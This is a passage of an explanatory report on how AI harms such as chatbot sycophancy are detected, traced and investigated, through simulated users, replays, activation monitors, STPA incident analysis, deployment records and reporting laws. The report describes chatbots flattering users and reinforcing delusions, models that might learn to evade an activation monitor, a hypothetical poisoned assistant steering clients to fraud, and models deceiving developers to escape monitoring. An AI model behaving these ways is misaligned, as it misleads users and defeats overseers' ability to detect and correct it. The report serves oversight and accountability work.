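Simulated users can respond to a chatbot over many turns, which a replay can't do. Researchers can also change the chatbot, its instructions or the user's personality without putting anyone at risk.

A test's results can depend heavily on the length of the conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of long chats with simulated users, one research assistant noted that ChatGPT running GPT-4o recognised a problem only towards the 15th turn, when it recommended rest and a crisis line. A test of one or two turns would have missed both the delay and the eventual good advice.

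Such tests are more trustworthy when the simulated users closely resemble people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both the simulators and the people dealt with the same AI customer-service agent and had the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its writing style, questions, reactions to errors, success rate and ratings matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was scored against another.

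The simulators were too easy to deal with. They gave all their details at once, rarely showed frustration, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. A company that used such ratings to look for flattery might miss it because its simulated users were too easily satisfied.

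More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes ordinary chat models as poor substitutes for people, and notes that this has led researchers to train simulators on human data. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested still scored below the best general models, at between 46.9 and 67.2.

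A study participant changing a flight is also very different from someone who believes they have made a great discovery, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model can simulate Allan Brooks. A company could test this by taking consenting users' old conversations, having the simulator replace the user halfway through, and comparing what it writes with what the person wrote.

### Audits from outside

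Researchers without access to a company's records can still test its product. They can create test accounts, ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what they see, or collect conversations that people donate. Test accounts give researchers the most control, but these accounts have no friends, history or beliefs. An earlier audit used 1,120 test accounts on X. Extensions record what real people see, as in the X experiment, but usually miss what happens in phone apps. Donated conversations are the most detailed, but come from people who chose to share them.

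Testing the product matters because it can behave differently from the model behind the API, as Grok 4 did. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 test questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through both ChatGPT's website and the API, with web search on and off. They asked each question three times in each setting. These are the shares of correct answers on one of the two tests, SafetyBench:

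| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| API | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| ChatGPT | 85.9% | 84.4% |

Search lowered the API's accuracy by 7.9 points and ChatGPT's by only 1.5, an interaction of 6.4 points. The API was more accurate than ChatGPT with search off but less accurate with search on, so testing only with search off would have given the wrong ranking for people who used search. Repeating the questions was also important, since in one setting the three answers disagreed for 21% of questions.

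The researchers used ChatGPT without logging in. This removed the effects of memory and personal settings, so their results don't cover those effects. Outsiders also depend on the company's word that the website and the API use the same weights.

Flattery can also differ between the API and ChatGPT. In the audit of long chats, GPT-4o's average sycophancy score was 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored 0.77 and 0.78. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that the audit reported no statistical test of this difference. If the difference is real, something in the software around GPT-4o made it less flattering but made no difference to GPT-5.

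Outsiders can also run replays, using donated conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of them with newer OpenAI models. On average, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for problems involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they would be of little use for studying beliefs that grow over weeks.

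### Who can run each test

| Method | Who can run it | What they need to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The company, or outsiders with donated conversations | The complete input, including system prompts, memory notes and search results, and the old model versions |
| Long comparison groups | The company, or outsiders if users can choose their version | Who had which version and when, and the same measure of harm for both groups |
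| Summaries of use | The company | Conversations with their dates, model versions and prompt versions |
| Audits of ratings and rewards | The company, or anyone for public collections | Both answers in each pair, who rated them, and each reward score separately |
| Simulated users | Anyone who can use the chatbot | Full transcripts and the simulator's version and instructions |
| Outside audits | Researchers, journalists and regulators | Complete answers, dates, account settings and every repeated attempt |

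Keeping all this for every user would create a serious privacy risk. A random sample is enough to replay common behaviour, but the company has to save it before anything goes wrong, because it can't reconstruct a deleted prompt or memory note.

### Tracing a rise in flattery

Suppose the share of a chatbot's answers that flatter the user rises from 10% in May to 18% in June. In between, the company released a new model and turned on memory.

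Staff should begin by checking the measurement. They can grade both months again with the same grader and have people check a sample. They also need to decide what counts as flattery, because an increase in polite encouragement calls for a different response than an increase in telling people they are geniuses. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports a moderate difference in affirming the user, with GPT-4o scoring 88.6 and GPT-5.4 scoring 61.7. For attributing grand significance, the scores were 45.1 and 6.7.

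Replay comes next, because it takes little time and exposes nobody to a new risk. The company first replays June's conversations with June's system, to check that the software reproduces the 18%. It then replays them with May's system, which had the old model and no memory. If this gives 11%, a change in what people asked explains one point of the increase. If the old model with memory gives 12% and the new model without memory gives 13%, as in the invented table above, most of the remaining 7 points come from the new model and memory acting together. The company can then switch memory off, which should bring flattery down to about 13%, and look for the cause with less urgency.

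Internal inspection can help researchers choose the next hypothesis. They would run the new model on the same messages with and without the memory notes and compare its activations. If a feature connected with admiration became much stronger with the notes, while one connected with agreement hardly changed, they could search the training data for personal profiles followed by praise and check whether the ratings or an automated judge rewarded that praise. Without such a clue, they might spend weeks on the wrong data.

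If the audit finds a suspicious reward, the company can train another version without it and replay the same conversations. If nothing else in the training changed, a drop in flattery would be strong evidence that the reward contributed to it. Before releasing the repaired version to everyone, the company should run simulated conversations of many turns and then a staged release, keeping some users on the earlier version with memory off. Only the staged release can show whether people come away with more accurate beliefs, which the company would have to measure by asking them.

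During the release, a monitor on the activations could detect the admiration feature and flag conversations for review. This may catch flattery in wording that a text-based grader misses. The company should avoid training the model not to trigger the monitor, because the model might learn to flatter in ways the monitor can't detect.

Researchers can also check whether the repair changed the mechanism or only hid its effects. If the company only added "do not flatter the user" to the system prompt, the feature might still respond to memory notes as strongly as before, and flattery could return when a long conversation weakens the instruction's effect. If retraining changed the mechanism, the feature should respond less strongly even without the instruction. A weaker response wouldn't prove that the repair worked, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere, as Gemma 2 apparently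 did. The company would still have to replay new conversations with memory switched back on and count the compliments in the replies.

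## Incident investigations and access to deployment records

Experiments can show which change caused a harm, but they don't explain why a company released that change or who could have stopped the release. Accident investigators in aviation and the chemical industry have studied such questions for decades. Their methods depend on records, and AI companies hold most of the records about their own products.

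### Safety as a control problem

Older safety methods look for the part that failed, which doesn't help when every part worked as designed. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives the example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor with new catalyst pellets and warming it with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown that the two substances didn't react, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. This time they reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then shut an outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas until the reactor exploded.

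Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats such an event as a failure of control. A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the current situation, updated by feedback. Wrong, late or missing feedback can lead to a dangerous action. At Moerdijk, the operators couldn't see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Managers and regulators are also controllers, and Dutch inspectors had mainly checked that Shell had the right written procedures.

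A method called CAST applies this model to accidents that have already happened, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies it in advance. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide STPA into four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.
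3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why a controller might take them, or why a safe command might have no effect.

A controller can go wrong by omitting a necessary action, taking a harmful one, acting at the wrong time, or stopping too soon or too late. The analyst also has to state the context, because braking is necessary when an aircraft is landing but dangerous when it is taking off.

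Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more. However, they developed STPA themselves, and Leveson acknowledges that few scientific studies have compared it with HAZOP, the usual method in chemical plants.

### The launch decision of April 2025

For ChatGPT's flattering update, the hazard might be "ChatGPT encourages users' false beliefs or harmful plans". A simplified control structure would look like this:

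| Controller | What it could do | Feedback it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Adjust the weights | Reward scores, including users' ratings | A strong enough signal against flattery |
| Staff who decided on the launch | Release, delay or withdraw the update | Test scores, A/B results, testers' impressions | A test for sycophancy |
| Model Behavior team | Raise concerns | Its own chats with the model | Apparently, the authority to block a release |
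| Users | Rate answers or stop using ChatGPT | The answers | An independent check on whether they deserved the praise |

The company's actions fit all four types of unsafe control, the last one loosely:

- Staff did not delay the launch when testers felt that something was off.
- They released an update that flattered users more than the previous version did.
- They began restoring the old model on Monday, days after the first complaints.
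- They stopped the rollback at the late-March version, which was also sycophantic.

The fourth step of STPA is to look for causes, and much of the cause here was the users' ratings. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem on the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors meant to detect touchdown also gave false signals when the lander's legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A thumbs-up is similarly ambiguous because users may also give one to a flattering answer. The A/B test relied on much the same feedback as the training.

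OpenAI described choosing between positive results and the testers' "subjective flags". Users' clicks also recorded subjective impressions, but from many more people. An investigator would want to know why the staff trusted the clicks more than the testers' flags.

Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing a control structure can reveal people who receive feedback but can't act on it. The Model Behavior team seems to have been in that position. The remedy would be to change who can stop a launch. But STPA lists possible causes without measuring them. Even with a sycophancy test, OpenAI might have released the update if the score had been only slightly worse than before.

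### The records an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from aviation and other fields to AI. They look for causes in three places: the system itself, such as its training or system prompt; its context, such as a misleading web page; and how it handled what it read. They class the April update as a problem in the system itself. To test such explanations, they want developers to keep the model version and complete input needed for a replay, the model's written reasoning, and logs from the surrounding software. They also ask for a change log for each new version, covering its training data, feedback, learning methods and software.

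*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes also logging changes to safeguards and the approval of each deployment, in records stored so that any tampering can be detected. For the April 2025 incident, the approval record may matter most, if it includes the A/B test results and the testers' messages.

A dated record of system prompts could also help establish how much of that update's behavior came from its system prompt and how much from training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's account focuses on training. With the prompts and weights from before and after the update, an investigator could test each combination on the same questions and separate the two effects.

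*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks this evidence by how long it lasts. Activations may disappear within a single request, and the assembled input usually disappears when the request ends unless the software logs it. Weights and training data last longest, but the developer usually keeps them. The people a harm affects first therefore tend to have the least access to the evidence that could explain it. Saving the input and the model version lets researchers study the activations later by running the same text through the same weights.

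Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate how access affects an investigation with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer, who can examine the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant has only its own logs and the components it controls. It can show that a suspicious database entry doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. An outside regulator sees only the assistant's answers, and by then the developer has updated the model.

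Their proposed remedy is a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each answer to the model version, settings and retrieved data behind it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their framework on a collection of real investigations. They also warn that even internal evidence such as activations can point to a cause but doesn't automatically prove it.

Slow harms are harder to investigate because they may never look like an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A gradual change in someone's beliefs would probably be even harder for a monitor to detect. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether one failure that affects many people counts as one incident or many, which can determine whether it is serious enough to report.

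### Which laws give access

Several laws now require AI companies or platforms to report problems or open their records, but most concentrate on severe events.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives information | Does it cover slow harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Regulators, auditors and approved researchers | Yes, on very large platforms |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | Only if they lead to a serious incident |
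| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's emergency services office | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State authorities | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | Probably not |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering harms like those on X and Facebook. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess the risks from their design and algorithms, including risks to elections, public debate and users' mental wellbeing, and keep the supporting documents for three years. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study such risks. A team like the one behind the X experiment could ask for records of what the feed recommended and whom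 people then followed, instead of relying on browser extensions. The law deals with platforms and search engines, so it fits Grok's public replies on X better than a private chat with ChatGPT.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses. The delay would make little difference to the six cases, because ordinary chatbots and social media feeds aren't on the high-risk list. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

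The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, whether the AI led to them directly or indirectly. A delusional episode that put a user in hospital could qualify, but a million people becoming slightly overconfident probably would not. Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident as soon as they establish that a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of it in most cases. That link is usually the hardest thing to establish when a harm develops slowly.

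California's law is narrower. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it requires reports when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and this leads to death or injury, when a catastrophic risk materialises, or when a developer loses control of a model and people die or are injured. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It could therefore require reports about some models with hidden aims, but not about ChatGPT's flattery.

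New York has adopted California's definition. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The Paypers describes the Illinois law as similar to California's and New York's, so the auditors will probably also concentrate on catastrophic risks.

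### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Consumer protection law may reveal more about slow harms, because it doesn't require a catastrophe. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

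The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and under its long-standing policy on unfairness, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The subpoena that 42 state attorneys general served on OpenAI in June is even more relevant to the flattery case because it covers records on sycophancy and user retention. Outsiders may not learn much from either investigation, since agencies generally keep such documents confidential unless they bring a case or publish their findings.

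Private lawsuits can also force companies to hand over records. Allan Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, and his lawyers can seek internal messages and test results related to his claims. If the case settles early, the public may never see them.

Courts can also stop a company from deleting evidence. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later told OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. An order like this could preserve evidence of a harm that develops slowly, but it also affects millions of people who have nothing to do with the case.

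### Privacy, secrecy and missing records

Removing names from deployment records doesn't fully protect the people in them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Long conversations about someone's health or marriage may also be easy to recognise. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping less data, but then investigators have less evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited time, which also limits storage costs, and extending that time if an investigation begins.

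A short retention period works better for investigating a sudden accident than a belief that grew over weeks. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Being flattered by a chatbot doesn't violate those policies, so the longer period wouldn't apply. The company also has agreements with some business customers under which it normally stores nothing.

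Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect. Disclosing a complete reward formula would help competitors, and a full description of the safeguards would help people get around them. The Digital Services Act lets a platform ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem. Giving investigators supervised access on the company's premises would protect these secrets better than publishing them, but outsiders would have to trust conclusions they couldn't check.

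Investigators also depend on what the company decided to record. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for investigating incidents. If a company never tests for sycophancy, it will have no sycophancy scores to give investigators. Its files may make a launch look careful because they contain only the measures on which the product did well.

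Even complete files don't include results from experiments that nobody ran. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators of severe incidents access to the original model version in its original environment, so that they can reconstruct what happened. But the reporting duties in these laws don't require a company to retrain a model, so nobody could use them to make OpenAI retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal and test the result.
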